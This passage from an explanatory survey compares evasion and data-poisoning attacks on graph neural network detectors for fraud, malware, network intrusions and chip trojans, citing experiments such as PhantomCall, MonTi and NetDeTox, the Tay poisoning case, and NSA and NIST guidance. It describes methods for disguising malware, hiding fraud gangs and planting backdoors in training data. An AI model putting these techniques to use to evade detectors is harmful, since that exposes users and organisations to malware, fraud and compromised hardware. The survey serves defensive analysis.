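A GNN may still be the wrong choice. *When Graph Structure Becomes a Liability* (2026) compared detectors on Elliptic, a collection of Bitcoin transactions, and trained them without any transactions from the test period. A random forest with 165 features per transaction had an F1 of 82.1%, higher than every GNN tested. Some of those features summarise neighbouring transactions, so the random forest had some information about links. The paper recommends trying such a model first and using a GNN only if it does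 better on new data.

### Detectors in use

According to *Graph Neural Networks in Real-Time Fraud Detection with Lambda Architecture* (2021), looking up neighbours more than two steps away in the graph can take hundreds of milliseconds, which is too long for a check during payment. *BRIGHT* (2022) avoids most of this delay by computing the descriptions of accounts and other entities in advance. It also bases each prediction only on earlier transactions, because learning from later ones would make the model seem more accurate in tests than it could be in use.

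Several operators have reported results:

- Weixin Pay, the payment service known as WeChat Pay outside China, uses a GNN to assess credit risk. *Empowering Credit Risk Detection in Weixin Pay with Billion-Scale Deep Graph Learning* (2026) reports that training takes 16 hours on eight graphics processors, and that scoring a million users takes 2.78 seconds.
- *Grad* (2025) had an AUC of 93.3% in an online test at WeChat Pay, where two models already in use had 78.0% and 80.3%.
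- *PromoGuardian* (2025) looks for customers who abuse promotions at Meituan, a Chinese e-commerce company. Its developers ran it in Meituan's production environment along with the detectors they compared it with.
- *GraphFAS* (2026) is not a GNN. It searches transaction graphs for useful features, which experts check before other models use them. It has been in production for over two years, and its developers report a tenfold improvement in finding hidden fraud groups in one application.

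These are the developers' own measurements. *Grad*'s test probably contained a much larger share of fraudsters than ordinary traffic does. Average precision (precision averaged over different alarm thresholds) is usually far lower than AUC when fraud is rare, but one of the older models had an average precision of 79%, about the same as its AUC. A tenfold improvement is also hard to interpret without knowing how many groups the older method found.

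### What a fraudster can add, and at what price

Fraudsters can add nodes or links to the graph by opening accounts, buying phones, paying honest merchants and writing genuine reviews. They can also avoid links by using a different phone for every account. They can't delete other people's payments or make a new account old.

Dongmo and Fokam Ninyim (2026), in *When Is a Relation Worth Trusting?*, argue that a detector should consider how much each link costs to fake. Reviewing a popular product creates links almost for free, whereas reusing an old account is expensive. They simulated fraudsters who added or removed links within a budget, then compared graph-based detectors with versions of the same models that ignored links. The attacked detectors did worse than the versions without links in 58 of 90 settings on six graphs. The study tested evasion attacks and assumed the costs instead of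 measuring what fraudsters pay.

Nodes with few links are the easiest to manipulate. If a fake review has nine neighbours with the value 1, adding one with the value 0 lowers the neighbours' average to 0.9. If it has only one such neighbour, the average falls to 0.5. If it has none, the average is the added neighbour's value, 0.

Links between reviews by the same author were the best guide to fraud in the Yelp data, but 82% of the fake reviews had no such link. Posting one honest-looking review from the same account would give such a fake review its first neighbour. Dongmo and Fokam Ninyim suggest ignoring a relation for nodes with too few links in it, but this helped in only two of the 17 relations they tested, one of which was the same-author relation.

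### Late fraud reports

Many fraud labels come from victims and investigators. *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026) reports that these labels take weeks to months to arrive and that investigators can examine only some of the cases. If an operator treats every unreported account as honest, a fraudster's unreported accounts enter the training data with false labels, even if the fraudster never attacks the labelling process.

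Suppose a gang opens 100 accounts that behave in the same distinctive way, and the bank has confirmed 40 of them as fraudulent when it retrains its model. The other 60 count as honest in the training data. A model that fits this data will give a new account with the same behaviour a 40% probability of fraud, so a detector with a 50% threshold will clear it. If the bank waits to retrain until it has confirmed 80, the probability rises to 80%, but the gang has more time to use its accounts.

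Some detectors allow for missing reports. *PU GNN* (2022) looks for online game players who reverse their payments after receiving what they bought. It treats unreported players as unlabelled instead of honest. *Spatio-Temporal Directed Graph Learning for Account Takeover Fraud Detection* (2025) judges a login session partly by the share of linked earlier sessions that were fraudulent, counting only those already investigated:

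$$r_v = \frac{n_v^{\text{fraud}}}{\max(1,\ n_v^{\text{lab}})}$$

Here $n_v^{\text{lab}}$ is the number of linked sessions with a known label and $n_v^{\text{fraud}}$ is the number known to be fraudulent. If a session has ten linked predecessors, and investigators have judged four of them and found one fraudulent, $r_v$ is 25%. If they have judged none, $r_v$ is 0, the same as for a session whose predecessors were all legitimate. The detector also receives $n_v^{\text{lab}}$, so it can tell these two cases apart.

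### Gangs that inject nodes

Choi and colleagues' attack, MonTi, adds nodes to the graph to hide a whole gang of fraudsters at once. It is an evasion attack because the attacker adds the nodes after the detector's training. The attacker knows the original graph and some of the labels but not the detector's weights, so he plans the attack on a surrogate model.

The researchers grouped fraudulent nodes into gangs in three datasets: fake news articles shared by the same Twitter user, fake Yelp reviews by the same author or about the same business in the same month, and related fraudulent claims at an insurer. MonTi generates the features and links of all the added nodes together. In the Yelp dataset, it added an average of 25 reviews and 2,120 links per gang, although the gangs in the test set had about five reviews each. It added an average of 52 articles per gang in the news dataset.

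The table shows the share of the gangs' nodes that each detector missed before and after the attack. The surrogate was a graph convolutional network.

| Detector | Fake news | Yelp | Insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARE-GNN | 48% → 88% | 30% → 56% | 16% → 19% |
| PC-GNN | 56% → 89% | 59% → 94% | 16% → 20% |
| GAGA | 22% → 41% | 28% → 30% | 16% → 27% |

PC-GNN, which also filters neighbours, missed 59% of the fake reviews on Yelp before the attack, so the attack added 35 percentage points to reach 94%. GAGA was more resistant on news and Yelp but not on insurance claims. These figures may understate what a better attack could do. When the surrogate on Yelp was CARE-GNN, CARE-GNN missed only 32% of the fake reviews after the attack. An attacker with a closer copy of the detector should do at least as well as one with a less similar model, so MonTi probably didn't find the best changes.

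Choi and colleagues conclude that large gangs are especially dangerous. On news data, their attack raised CARE-GNN's miss rate from 48% to 59% for the smallest gangs and from 55% to 99% for the largest. But the attack let gangs add more articles if they were larger or had more neighbours. By the paper's formula, the smallest gangs could add one article each and the largest about 50 or more, which may explain much of the difference.

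The number of added links also seems to matter more than their exact placement. In another test on news, CARE-GNN missed 89% of the gangs' articles after the full attack and 80% when MonTi placed the links at random.

A real gang couldn't place links so freely. A new Yelp review gets links to all reviews that give the same business the same rating, whether or not those links help the gang. The gang can link a new review to an author's existing review only if it controls that author's account.

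Heijmans, Bilgi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Adversarially Robust Multigraph Neural Networks for Financial Crime Analysis*, tested attacks that hide money laundering by changing the recipients of payments while keeping the senders. They treated repeated payments between two accounts as separate links, so an attack could redirect one and leave the rest. They also tried to preserve the number of payment loops among two or three accounts, because a bank might notice a change. These attacks hid far more laundering than simpler changes did. They are also evasion attacks, and they assume an attacker who knows the whole model and can redirect anyone's payments, whereas a launderer controls only their own.

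### Poisoning a fraud detector

Choi and colleagues did not study poisoning because they considered it expensive and difficult, given the amount of training data. Zhu, Lai and colleagues (2022) had already designed a poisoning attack on GNN fraud detectors in *From Bi-Level to One-Level*, although Choi and colleagues describe their own work as the first on the weaknesses of such detectors. The poisoning attack's targets included GEM, which Alipay developed to find malicious accounts, and FdGars, a detector for fake app reviews.

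The attacker adds or removes links while the operator is collecting data, so the detector trains on a false graph. Zhu and colleagues avoid the two-level problem described earlier by using a simplified surrogate whose trained weights follow directly from a formula:

$$W^* = (P^\top D P + \xi I)^{-1} P^\top D Y$$

Here $P$ holds the nodes' features after two rounds of averaging over neighbours, and $Y$ holds the labels. $D$ gives more weight to the rare fraudulent nodes, and $\xi$ is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. Changing a link changes $P$, so the attacker can calculate the effect on the weights without retraining. The attacker then looks for the changes that most reduce the detector's overall accuracy.

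This attack poisons fraud detectors, but the GNN experiments used two citation networks and a blogging network rather than fraud data. In these graphs, 150 to 300 nodes were labelled as anomalies. The attacker also knows the whole graph and can change any link. Zhu and colleagues did use a Bitcoin trading network, but to attack OddBall, which is not a GNN. Their earlier paper, *BinarizedAttack* (2021), also focused on OddBall.

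In the Bitcoin experiment described earlier, Zhang and colleagues poisoned a GNN with fraud data, but their attacker could change labels directly and rewrite other people's payments. No published experiment seems to have tested a more realistic fraudster, who adds only his own accounts and payments, gets false labels only through late reports, and waits for the operator to retrain. Such a test would need data that record when each payment took place and when each fraud report arrived.

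## Would an attacker do better to disguise the input than to poison the training data?

Disguising the input is usually easier. A malware author controls his own program and an intruder controls his own traffic, but neither normally controls what a security company trains on. An attacker can also start disguising inputs after the detector is in use, and may be able to try again if one disguise fails. A poisoner has to act before training, perhaps months ahead, and may never learn whether his examples reached the training set.

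An attacker can reuse a backdoor because it works for every input that carries the trigger, while evasion usually takes a new search for each input. Suppose planting a backdoor takes 100 hours and adding the trigger to a file takes almost no time. *PhantomCall* (2026), an evasion attack on malware detectors, produced about 26 successful files an hour against one GNN, so the backdoor saves time only if the attacker needs more than 2,600 disguised files. If there is an even chance that the poisoned examples end up in the training data, the break-even point doubles to 5,200. Targeted poisoning can't be reused like a backdoor, because an attacker who uses mislabelled copies, as in Bi-Iocane, has to prepare new ones for each target.

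Evasion experiments vary in realism. Some researchers alter a working circuit or program and check that it still does its job. Others edit only the graph and may make changes that would be impossible in a working program.

### Rewriting a chip design

AttackGNN (2024) rewrites whole netlists. According to *NetDeTox*, it uses reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a reward, to find sequences of standard design-software steps that mislead a GNN. It defeated the piracy detector GNN4IP and two tools for analysing other people's chips, GNN-RE and OMLA. GNN-RE works out which part of a circuit each gate belongs to, and OMLA predicts the secret key that unlocks a protected design. Misleading these two tools can help an honest designer, and Alrahis and colleagues point out that backdoors could help in the same way.

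NetDeTox makes smaller changes. It uses reinforcement learning to select groups of gates and a language model to plan how to rewrite the circuitry around them. It rejects any rewrite that changes what the circuit does. The attacker can submit any netlist to the detector and see the score, but doesn't know the detector's weights, design or training data.

The attack brought GNN4IP's similarity score to zero or below, the paper's definition of success, in 168 of 186 attempts (90.3%). Six language models each rewrote the same 31 netlists. All 31 were versions of three small circuits, so the result is weak evidence about large commercial designs. The experiments didn't include a trojan detector.

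The disguise can also make the chip more expensive, because a larger netlist takes up more area on every chip the thief makes. On one of the three circuits, the rewritten netlists were about the same size as the originals or smaller. On the other two, most grew by more than half, and one more than tripled. The trigger in PoisonedGNN avoids this cost because ordinary design software removes the trigger before manufacture.

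Sreekumar, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether an attacker could evade trojan detectors in *TrojanGYM*. The attacker can edit a design's source code and uses a language model to write a trojan into it. The altered design has to compile and pass the same tests as the original. If a GNN then flags it, the language model receives the detector's confidence scores and tries again, up to four times. The tests confirm that the circuit still does its ordinary job, but not that the trojan works, because a well-made trojan stays dormant during testing.

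Up to 68.75% of the trojans evaded detection. That is 11 out of 16, which would fit four kinds of trojan in each of the four designs tested. With a sample this small, the true rate could be quite different.

An attacker may not need to adapt a trojan to the detector. Sreekumar and colleagues found that the original GNN4TJ often misclassified designs with trojans written by language models, or failed to finish processing them. A detector of this type reportedly caught none of the trojans from an earlier attack, GHOST. Sreekumar and colleagues attribute this mainly to the detector never having trained on similar trojans. Their improved version of GNN4TJ raised detection on the hardest designs from 0% to 60%. A vendor might evade a detector trained only on the older public benchmarks by writing an unfamiliar trojan, which is much easier than recruiting a dishonest trainer.

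### Adding harmless code to malware

*Semantics-preserving Reinforcement Learning Attack Against Graph Neural Networks for Malware Detection* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2020) presents SRL, an attack that disguises control flow graphs by inserting instructions that have no effect. SRL uses the detector's probability to decide which instructions to insert and where. It evaded both GNNs tested every time. However, *PhantomCall* describes SRL as changing only the graph's features, without producing a program that runs.

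PhantomCall changes the program itself. It adds functions that run but do nothing useful and makes existing functions call them. The calls matter because, as described earlier, unconnected functions can't lower any number in MalGraph's vector for the program.

The experiments used Windows malware collected in 2025 that the detectors had recognised before the attack. SAFE+GNN, a second GNN, uses only the function call graph. The last column gives the share of evasive files that behaved like the originals when the researchers ran them in an isolated environment.

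| Detector | GNN? | Evasion with a 0.1% false-alarm limit | Evasion with a 1% limit | Behaviour preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MalGraph | Yes | 96.8% | 96.9% | 90–93% |
| SAFE+GNN | Yes | 97.4% | 85.0% | 94–97% |
| MalConv | No | 100% | 98.3% | 86–87% |

If the files tested for behaviour were typical, about 87–90% of the malware both evaded MalGraph and still worked. Most of these files needed a change at only one place in the program. SAFE+GNN's output was harder to change because the model averages over all functions, so the attacker had to add thousands of functions. This made the typical file 5% to 16.5% bigger. UPX and Enigma, two existing tools for packing or protecting programs, each got less than 3% of the malware past MalGraph.

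A complete antivirus product can still catch a file that evades a GNN. The commercial engines Bitdefender, Microsoft Defender and Norton each missed only 14–18% of the disguised files. These engines also look for known byte patterns, imported functions and suspicious behaviour, which the added functions do not remove. ClamAV, which relies on signatures, missed 74%. Some engines may have missed some of these files even before they were disguised.

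PhantomCall and Bi-Iocane both attacked MalGraph, so evasion and poisoning can be roughly compared, although the two studies trained it on different files. Bi-Iocane added 100 mislabelled copies of each target to the training data, and MalGraph then misclassified 90% of the targets. PhantomCall did at least as well without any access to training data. But Bi-Iocane's attacker didn't need to see MalGraph's output, and the same poisoned files misled seven other detectors, whereas PhantomCall searched for a separate disguise for each detector.

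### Adding ordinary traffic

An intruder can add to a network's record of his traffic but can't delete it. *Problem space structural adversarial attacks for Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Venturi, Stabili and Marchetti, 2024) limits its attacker to such additions. He controls some computers in a company's network and knows that a GNN probably monitors it. He can't see the detector's output or access the equipment that records traffic or builds the graph. The paper also excludes traffic with forged source addresses, because many networks block it.

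The main attack adds ordinary connections from the compromised computers to randomly chosen computers. The malicious flows don't change, so the intrusion still works. But E-GraphSAGE, the detector described earlier, averages all of an endpoint's flows, so the ordinary ones dilute the malicious ones.

Adding one flow per compromised endpoint was enough to hide most botnet traffic from E-GraphSAGE. That can still be a lot of flows, because the detector counts every combination of address and port as a separate endpoint. It meant adding 13,755 flows to the 20,284 malicious ones from a botnet called Neris, and 201 to the 204 from another called Menti. Menti therefore had about one malicious flow per endpoint, so a single ordinary flow could make up half of the average over an endpoint's flows.

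Denial-of-service attacks, which flood a target with traffic, remained detectable. They had about 23 malicious flows per endpoint, so one added ordinary flow made up only about 4% of the average. This doesn't fully explain the result, because detection also held up with 20 added flows per endpoint. Venturi and colleagues suggest that the attacker had too few endpoints to affect the graph much.

E-GraphSAGE was much better at resisting changes to the malicious flows themselves. When the attacker lengthened or padded these flows, detection by a random forest, which judges each flow separately, fell to about 10% on the botnet data. E-GraphSAGE's detection barely changed because the links in the graph protected it, though the same links exposed it to another kind of disguise.

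These attacks are more realistic than arbitrary changes to a graph, but the researchers only simulated them by adding flows to recorded traffic. On a live network, an intruder would have to send ordinary traffic from the same ports as the malicious traffic, and the added connections might attract attention for other reasons.

### Does the attacker need the detector's scores?

Most of these attacks rely on the detector's numerical output:

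| Attack | Sees scores? | What the researchers altered | Check that it still works |
|---|---|---|---|
| *NetDeTox* | Yes | Netlists | Compared the circuit's function |
| *TrojanGYM* | Yes | Design source code | Compiled and tested the design |
| SRL | Yes | Graph features only | None on a running program |
| *PhantomCall* | Yes | Windows programs | Ran samples in isolation |
| Venturi and colleagues | No | Recorded network flows | Malicious flows left unchanged |

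AttackGNN also learns from the detector's response. A score helps because it shows whether a failed attempt came closer to evading detection. If a change lowers the estimated probability that a program is malware from 99% to 80%, the attacker can keep it and look for another. He can't tell that the change helped if the detector only returns "malicious" both times.

Hiding the scores would make such a search harder, though these experiments don't measure by how much. The closest evidence comes from attacks that used random changes instead of a guided search. Zhang and colleagues inserted harmless instructions at random and evaded their two GNNs 45% and 72% of the time, compared with 100% for SRL. A version of PhantomCall that made one random choice at each place in the program evaded MalGraph 42–48% of the time, about half as often as the guided version.

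An attacker who sees only the detector's verdicts can still make several attempts. If each random disguise had an independent 42% chance of success, at least one of three attempts would succeed about 80% of the time. The real rate would probably be lower, because some files are harder to disguise than others. Attackers can also practise on their own detector, as in the MonTi attack on fraud detectors. *PhantomCall* cites a malware attack that needs only verdicts. Adding ordinary traffic worked without any feedback.

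How much an attacker can learn about a detector depends on the industry. Malware authors can install an antivirus product or submit files to VirusTotal. Chip vendors usually can't query a customer's in-house detector, and intruders may not know which product a company uses.

Hiding the detector's scores would do less to stop poisoning than to stop disguised inputs. A dishonest trainer already has the model, and Bi-Iocane queries the scanners that supply the labels, not the detector trained on those labels. GRAFT is an exception among the trojan attacks, because the attacker uses the detector's outputs to train an imitation before choosing where to put the trigger.

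### Getting caught

Testing a disguise can expose the attacker. Zhang and colleagues cite research showing that many malware authors test unfinished programs by submitting them to VirusTotal. They learn which scanners recognise the file, but leave a copy that security companies can study. In the example Zhang and colleagues give, somebody submitted the LeakerLocker malware in November 2016, eight months before analysts found it widely in use.

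A disguise can also leave traces. PhantomCall puts its added code in a new section of the file. A simple check for such sections caught every disguised file but flagged 9.5% of harmless programs. A narrower check, which looked for added sections whose functions make no calls, caught 99.9% of disguised files and flagged 0.1% of harmless programs.

The attacker could defeat the narrower check by making the added functions call one another, which reduced the check's detection rate to 10.5%. But the extra calls also made the disguise less effective against the GNNs. With false alarms limited to 1%, the evasion rate against SAFE+GNN fell from 85.0% to 50.7%, possibly because connected dummy functions form a pattern that the network can recognise.

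Discovery would probably set back a poisoner more than an attacker who disguises inputs. A defender who recognises one disguised file may still miss others with different changes. But if the defender finds a backdoor's trigger, he can search for it in every later input and remove the training examples that contain it. The poisoned examples also stay in the data, where somebody may find them years later. However, a poisoner doesn't have to submit repeated test files while the detector is in use.

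### After the detector is retrained

Retraining on disguised examples can stop simple evasion attacks. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, it cut the success rate of random insertion to 2%, but SRL, which could use the retrained detector's scores to find new disguises, still succeeded 85% of the time.

PhantomCall had mixed results against retrained detectors. The researchers trained each detector further on 300 disguised malware files and 300 harmless ones, then ran the attack again. With false alarms limited to 1%, the attack success rate fell from 97.1% to 82.7% for MalGraph and from 85.0% to 26.3% for SAFE+GNN. These rates are for disguises made after the retraining. Files disguised earlier might do worse, since the attacker chose them to fool the old version.

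Retraining can also work before an attack. Galli, Venturi and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Network Intrusion Detection Systems Based on Graph Neural Networks*, first trained E-GraphSAGE on normal data. They then continued training with extra copies of benign flows attached to endpoints with few connections. This trained the detector not to classify the rest of an endpoint's traffic as safe because of an ordinary connection. The method required no examples of actual evasion attacks.

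The biggest improvement was on Menti. When the attacker added ordinary connections, the original detector found an average of 2.7% of the malicious flows, and the retrained one found 92.6%. After retraining, the average F1 on unaltered traffic rose slightly, from 95.9% to 96.2% on the botnet data and from 99.4% to 99.5% on the other dataset. Improvements were smaller for some kinds of attack, and no retrained detector caught everything.

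Galli and colleagues caution that this kind of training generally works only against attacks that resemble the training examples. Their training examples were similar to the main attack they tested, and the attacker couldn't see the detector's predictions. An attacker who could query the retrained detector might find another weakness, as SRL and PhantomCall did.

If the poisoned examples stay in the dataset, a company that trains a new model from scratch will probably teach it the same backdoor. If the backdoor is only in a model supplied by somebody else, the company can remove it by training its own model on clean data. That would work against BadGNN, the hidden second network in *Graph Neural Networks for Hardware Vulnerability Analysis*.

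### When poisoning is the better choice

Poisoning makes the most sense for attackers who can already influence the training data or the model. A firm that trains a company's trojan detector, for example, can add a backdoor with little extra work. A malware author has much less reason to try if they must get dozens of files into a dataset without controlling which ones the builder selects.

Poisoning is also more attractive if the attacker can't test a disguise or try again. A chip vendor may have only one chance to get an infected block past a customer, because a rejected block could lead to an investigation. If the vendor works with the firm that trains the detector, they can check in advance that the backdoor hides the trojan. Without such an accomplice, the vendor could train its own copy of a published detector and test disguises on that, but it wouldn't know how closely the copy matched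 the customer's detector.

A third reason to poison the training data is that the attacker can't change the input, or that changing it is impractical. He may want a detector to miss malware already on thousands of computers, or to flag a competitor's program. He can't alter those files to mislead the detector, but he can achieve either goal with targeted poisoning.

Network intrusion detection is a partial exception. Venturi and colleagues note that an intruder can send malicious traffic to an innocent computer so that the detector also flags that computer's ordinary connections. The intruder could therefore cause false alarms about someone else without touching the training data. The paper's attack results cover only missed malicious traffic, so they don't show how well this would work.

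Finally, a backdoor is useful to someone who expects to attack the same detector many times and can put the same trigger in every input. A backdoor therefore suits a group that produces thousands of malware files better than an intruder with one target. The trigger would still have to survive any processing of the files, and the detector's owner would have to keep training on the poisoned data.

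## Why does poisoning matter more here than on benchmark tasks?

Researchers tested many of the attacks described above on citation networks, where a mistake does almost no harm. A poisoned GNN might file a paper under the wrong subject, and a few readers may overlook it until someone corrects the entry. But if a poisoned detector clears a chip design that contains a trojan, a company might manufacture 100,000 chips with the trojan, which no software update could remove.

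The argument that poisoning matters more in security has four premises:

1. Someone profits from a particular error.
2. That person can influence the training data.
3. The error is costly and hard to notice or undo.
4. Ordinary validation does not reveal it.

Citation networks meet some of these conditions too. Authors can influence the links by choosing which papers to cite, and ordinary validation would miss a backdoor there as easily as in a malware detector. Security differs mainly in the attacker's incentives and the consequences of a mistake, since hardly anyone would profit from a misclassified paper and the harm would be small.

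### Who profits?

The clearest real example is an attack on Gmail's spam filter. According to Vassilev and colleagues, attackers sent millions of emails around 2016 to change what the filter learned, so that their later malicious emails would get through. Because spammers send so many messages, they can benefit many times from one lasting change to the filter.

Some attackers poison a model to get attention. Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016, learned from its conversations with users. MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, describes how users fed it racist language, partly through a function that made it repeat whatever they typed. Microsoft took it down in less than a day. The attack was easy to notice because the attackers wanted everyone to see the result, whereas a malware author or dishonest chip vendor wants the model's mistake to go unnoticed.

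### Can the attacker reach the training data?

Vassilev and colleagues write that poisoning is difficult in practice because the attacker needs some control over training. In the three documented cases they list (Tay, Gmail and VirusTotal), the attackers exploited a system that kept learning after release. Many security detectors also need regular retraining.

The VirusTotal case is the closest to the malware detectors discussed earlier. Somebody used a tool to rewrite a sample of common ransomware into many variants, then uploaded them. Several antivirus vendors classified the variants as that ransomware, although most of them wouldn't run. AVID's *VirusTotal Poisoning* (2023) reports that McAfee researchers investigated after noticing an unusual rise in reports of this ransomware. The variants shared 74% to 98% of their code, and all had the same compilation time.

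This case shows that an outsider can get misleading files into the data that security companies use. It is weaker evidence that poisoning can disable a detector, because these accounts don't describe any working ransomware that got through as a result. They also don't identify the affected models as GNNs.

Corrupting public data can be cheap. The US National Security Agency's *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance written with other US, Australian, British and New Zealand agencies, discusses large image datasets that consist of lists of web addresses. If a listed domain expires, anyone can buy it and replace the content that later users download. Enough domains for an effective attack often cost about $1,000, and for one dataset as little as $60. This method wouldn't work on VirusTotal, which stores the files themselves.

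It is harder for an attacker to get access to the training of a hardware trojan detector. A company that trains its own detector on designs it has chosen is much less exposed to poisoning than one that hires someone else to train it.

### What does the error cost?

A missed attack produces no alarm, so nobody has a reason to investigate. A trojan may stay dormant for years after the chip is sold. An antivirus company can update its product once it discovers a malware campaign, but the update won't recover stolen files. Fraud is easier to discover because victims notice missing money, though they may report it late.

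Poisoning can also make a detector flag harmless things. Vassilev and colleagues describe an early experiment that trained a spam filter, not a GNN, on spam with words from legitimate emails added. The filter then blocked more legitimate mail. If a detector makes enough mistakes of this kind, its owner may have to turn it off.

False alarms can hide real attacks too. Suppose a detector checks one million harmless events a day and wrongly flags 0.01% of them. A team that can investigate 200 alarms a day has time for all 100 false alarms. If poisoning raises the rate to 0.1%, accuracy on harmless events falls by only 0.09 percentage points, but the team gets 1,000 false alarms and can investigate about a fifth of them. If it chooses at random, it will probably miss a real attack that the detector flagged.

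Antivirus companies have already seen false labels spread. In 2010, the antivirus company Kaspersky Lab publicised an experiment, described in a Reuters report that KrebsOnSecurity (2015) quotes. A German computer magazine created ten harmless files and told VirusTotal that Kaspersky's product detected them as malicious. (Kaspersky Lab (2015) says it uploaded 20 harmless files.) Within a week and a half, as many as 14 other security companies had declared the files dangerous. A dataset builder who required ten detections, the common threshold mentioned earlier, could therefore have labelled some of these files malicious.

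Boris Sharov, the head of the rival company Dr.Web, told KrebsOnSecurity about a similar test. His company sent slightly modified harmless files to a testing laboratory, where seven antivirus products flagged them. A week later, half of all the products did. Sharov argued that a company that analysed every file itself would never be fooled this way. He had a commercial interest in saying so, but the two tests had similar results.

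False labels also caused real disruption. Kaspersky Lab says that in 2012 an unknown source uploaded bad files to VirusTotal, causing false detections at several companies, including Kaspersky. Antivirus vendors met privately in October 2013 to discuss the incidents, and in 2015 Kaspersky Lab said it still didn't know who was responsible. iTnews' *Kaspersky faked malware to harm rivals* reports two former employees' allegation that Kaspersky had tricked competitors' products, some of which deleted or disabled important files on customers' computers. The company denies this.

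The errors in the 2010 experiment seem to have spread because companies copied one another's verdicts, not because a model learned from poisoned examples. But a GNN trained on those verdicts would still have received false labels.

### Would ordinary validation reveal it?

Suppose a detector checks 1,000,000 files, of which 10,000 are malicious, and is 99% accurate. An attacker poisons it so that it misses one campaign of 50 malicious files, all of which it would otherwise have caught. Nothing else changes:

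| Measure | Original detector | Poisoned detector |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 99.000% | 98.995% |
| False alarms | 9,500 | 9,500 |
| Recall on all malware | 95.0% | 94.5% |
| Recall on the campaign | 100% | 0% |

The detector misses every file in the campaign, but its accuracy falls by only 0.005 percentage points. Even if the owner had correct labels for all one million files, the standard error of the measured accuracy would be about 0.01 points, twice the drop.

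A real test set would be smaller. A random sample of 20,000 files would contain about 200 malicious files, including on average one from the campaign. The original detector would miss about ten of the 200, give or take three, so one more miss would not stand out. A test set collected before the campaign began would contain none of its files.

If the owner knew which campaign to test, a handful of missed files would be enough to raise suspicion. They wouldn't prove poisoning, because files in a campaign resemble one another, so even an unpoisoned detector can miss them all.

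Vassilev and colleagues make the same distinction between broad and narrow attacks. They note that attacks on overall accuracy usually show up in standard measures such as precision and recall, but they call targeted attacks "notoriously challenging" to defend against. They cite work on subpopulation poisoning, which targets a whole group of similar inputs, such as the campaign in this example. The attacker needs to know little about the model, and the number of poisoned examples required depends on the size of the group, not the size of the whole dataset. That work also includes a proof that, under certain conditions, no defence can prevent such attacks.

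Without some assumption about the attack, a defender also can't distinguish a backdoor from a pattern that occurs naturally in the data, according to another result that Vassilev and colleagues cite. For example, if every program from one honest company contains the same unusual function, a detector may learn that the function indicates a harmless program. An attacker's trigger could look the same in the training data.

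However, validation sometimes reveals poisoning. A buyer would have a good chance of noticing the accuracy lost to PoisonedGNN's smallest triggers. Bi-Iocane fits the fourth premise much better because it barely changed MalGraph's results on other files.

### Reasons the danger may be smaller

Circuits and programs must still work after an attacker alters them, which rules out many attacks that succeed on benchmarks. This restriction hardly reduced the GTA attack's success on Android apps, but it may matter more for chips, where design software can remove a trigger. The restriction offers less protection against the Bi-Iocane attack, which leaves the target program unchanged.

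A security company also rarely relies on one detector. If a poisoned GNN misses all 50 files in the campaign and a second check catches 80% of them, ten get through. The second check helps only if it makes different mistakes. Two models trained on the same mislabelled files may both miss the campaign, as the eight detectors poisoned by Bi-Iocane often did.

Adding a second model can even weaken a detector. MITRE ATLAS describes an evasion attack on a malware detector from the security company Cylance. Researchers found that a second model could override the main one if it rated a file as safe. They added features of known harmless files to malware, and the second model then rated the malware as safe. A second model is safer if it can raise its own alarms but can't cancel those of the main model.

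Intruders also have to evade defences other than the file scanner. *Use of Graph Neural Networks in Aiding Defensive Cyber Operations* (Mitra, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) organises defences around a widely used seven-stage model of an attack, with stages including delivery, installation and remote control. A company that misses a malicious file on delivery may still detect its connection to the attacker's server, while a chip buyer who misses a trojan has fewer later chances to detect it.

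Finally, there are few documented cases of poisoning. Attackers may rarely try it because disguising an input is usually easier, or defenders may rarely notice it. McAfee's researchers had unusually obvious clues, including a sudden rise in reports and identical compilation times, which a more careful attacker might not leave. Since both explanations are plausible, we can infer little from the small number of cases about how often poisoning happens.

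### What official guidance recommends

The US standards institute NIST, which published Vassilev and colleagues' taxonomy, has no power to enforce its advice. To limit targeted poisoning, the taxonomy recommends controlling who can change the training data, checking and cleaning the data, and recording where they came from. The NSA gives more detailed instructions:

- Keep a signed record of every change to the data, to which users can add entries but from which they can't delete any.
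- Use cryptographic hashes, short codes calculated from a file's contents, to detect later alterations.
- Validate the model again whenever new data or user feedback enters it.
- Ask suppliers of datasets and models to certify that they contain no known compromised data.

These measures protect data from tampering after collection but do less against examples that were false from the start. If VirusTotal's scanners mislabel a file, the dataset builder can put a valid signature on a record with the wrong label. Once somebody discovered the mistake, a complete record would help the builder find other files from the same source. Certification has a similar weakness because a dishonest trainer could sign a false statement, although the buyer might then have a legal claim.

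For data collected from the web, the NSA suggests trusting an item only if it appears on many sites, because an attacker would have to corrupt them all. Antivirus labels already rely on similar agreement. The 2010 experiment shows how this can fail. If 14 companies copy one verdict, a dataset builder sees 15 detections that all come from a single independent opinion.

The NSA also suggests that a slow decline in performance probably reflects ordinary changes in the data, while an abrupt one is more likely to come from an attack. This distinction would help against a poisoner who damages the whole detector, but not in the 50-file example, where performance barely changes. It could also mislead defenders if an intruder shifts a detector's baseline gradually.

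### Comparing the four uses

The premises don't apply equally to all four uses. The table combines the evidence from the earlier sections:

| | Hardware trojans | Malware | Intrusions | Fraud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who supplies the data? | Public benchmark collections and design vendors | App developers and anyone who submits files | The organisation's own computers and network | Customers, including fraudsters |
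| Who supplies the labels? | Dataset builders, or a hired trainer | Mostly antivirus engines | Often nobody; the owner assumes past activity was normal | Victims, investigators and automatic filters |
| What can an attacker change? | A circuit he sells, if it still works; the labels too if he trains the detector | His own files and sometimes the engines' verdicts on them | Activity on computers he controls | His own accounts, payments and reviews |
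| What does a miss cost? | Every chip made from the design may be compromised | Stolen or damaged files on many computers | Stolen data and continued access | Mostly money |
| Can the owner correct it later? | Rarely after manufacture | Yes for new infections, but not for stolen data | Yes, if someone finds the intruder | Often, once reports arrive |
| Are GNNs in real use? | Research prototypes | Commercial products use machine learning; the GNN evidence comes from experiments | Tests on recorded activity | WeChat Pay and Meituan report using them |

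The argument is strongest for malware detection, because attackers have a clear motive, anyone can submit files, and experiments have shown that a few mislabelled copies can change the verdict on a chosen program. Its main weakness is the lack of evidence that a poisoned GNN has caused harm outside an experiment.

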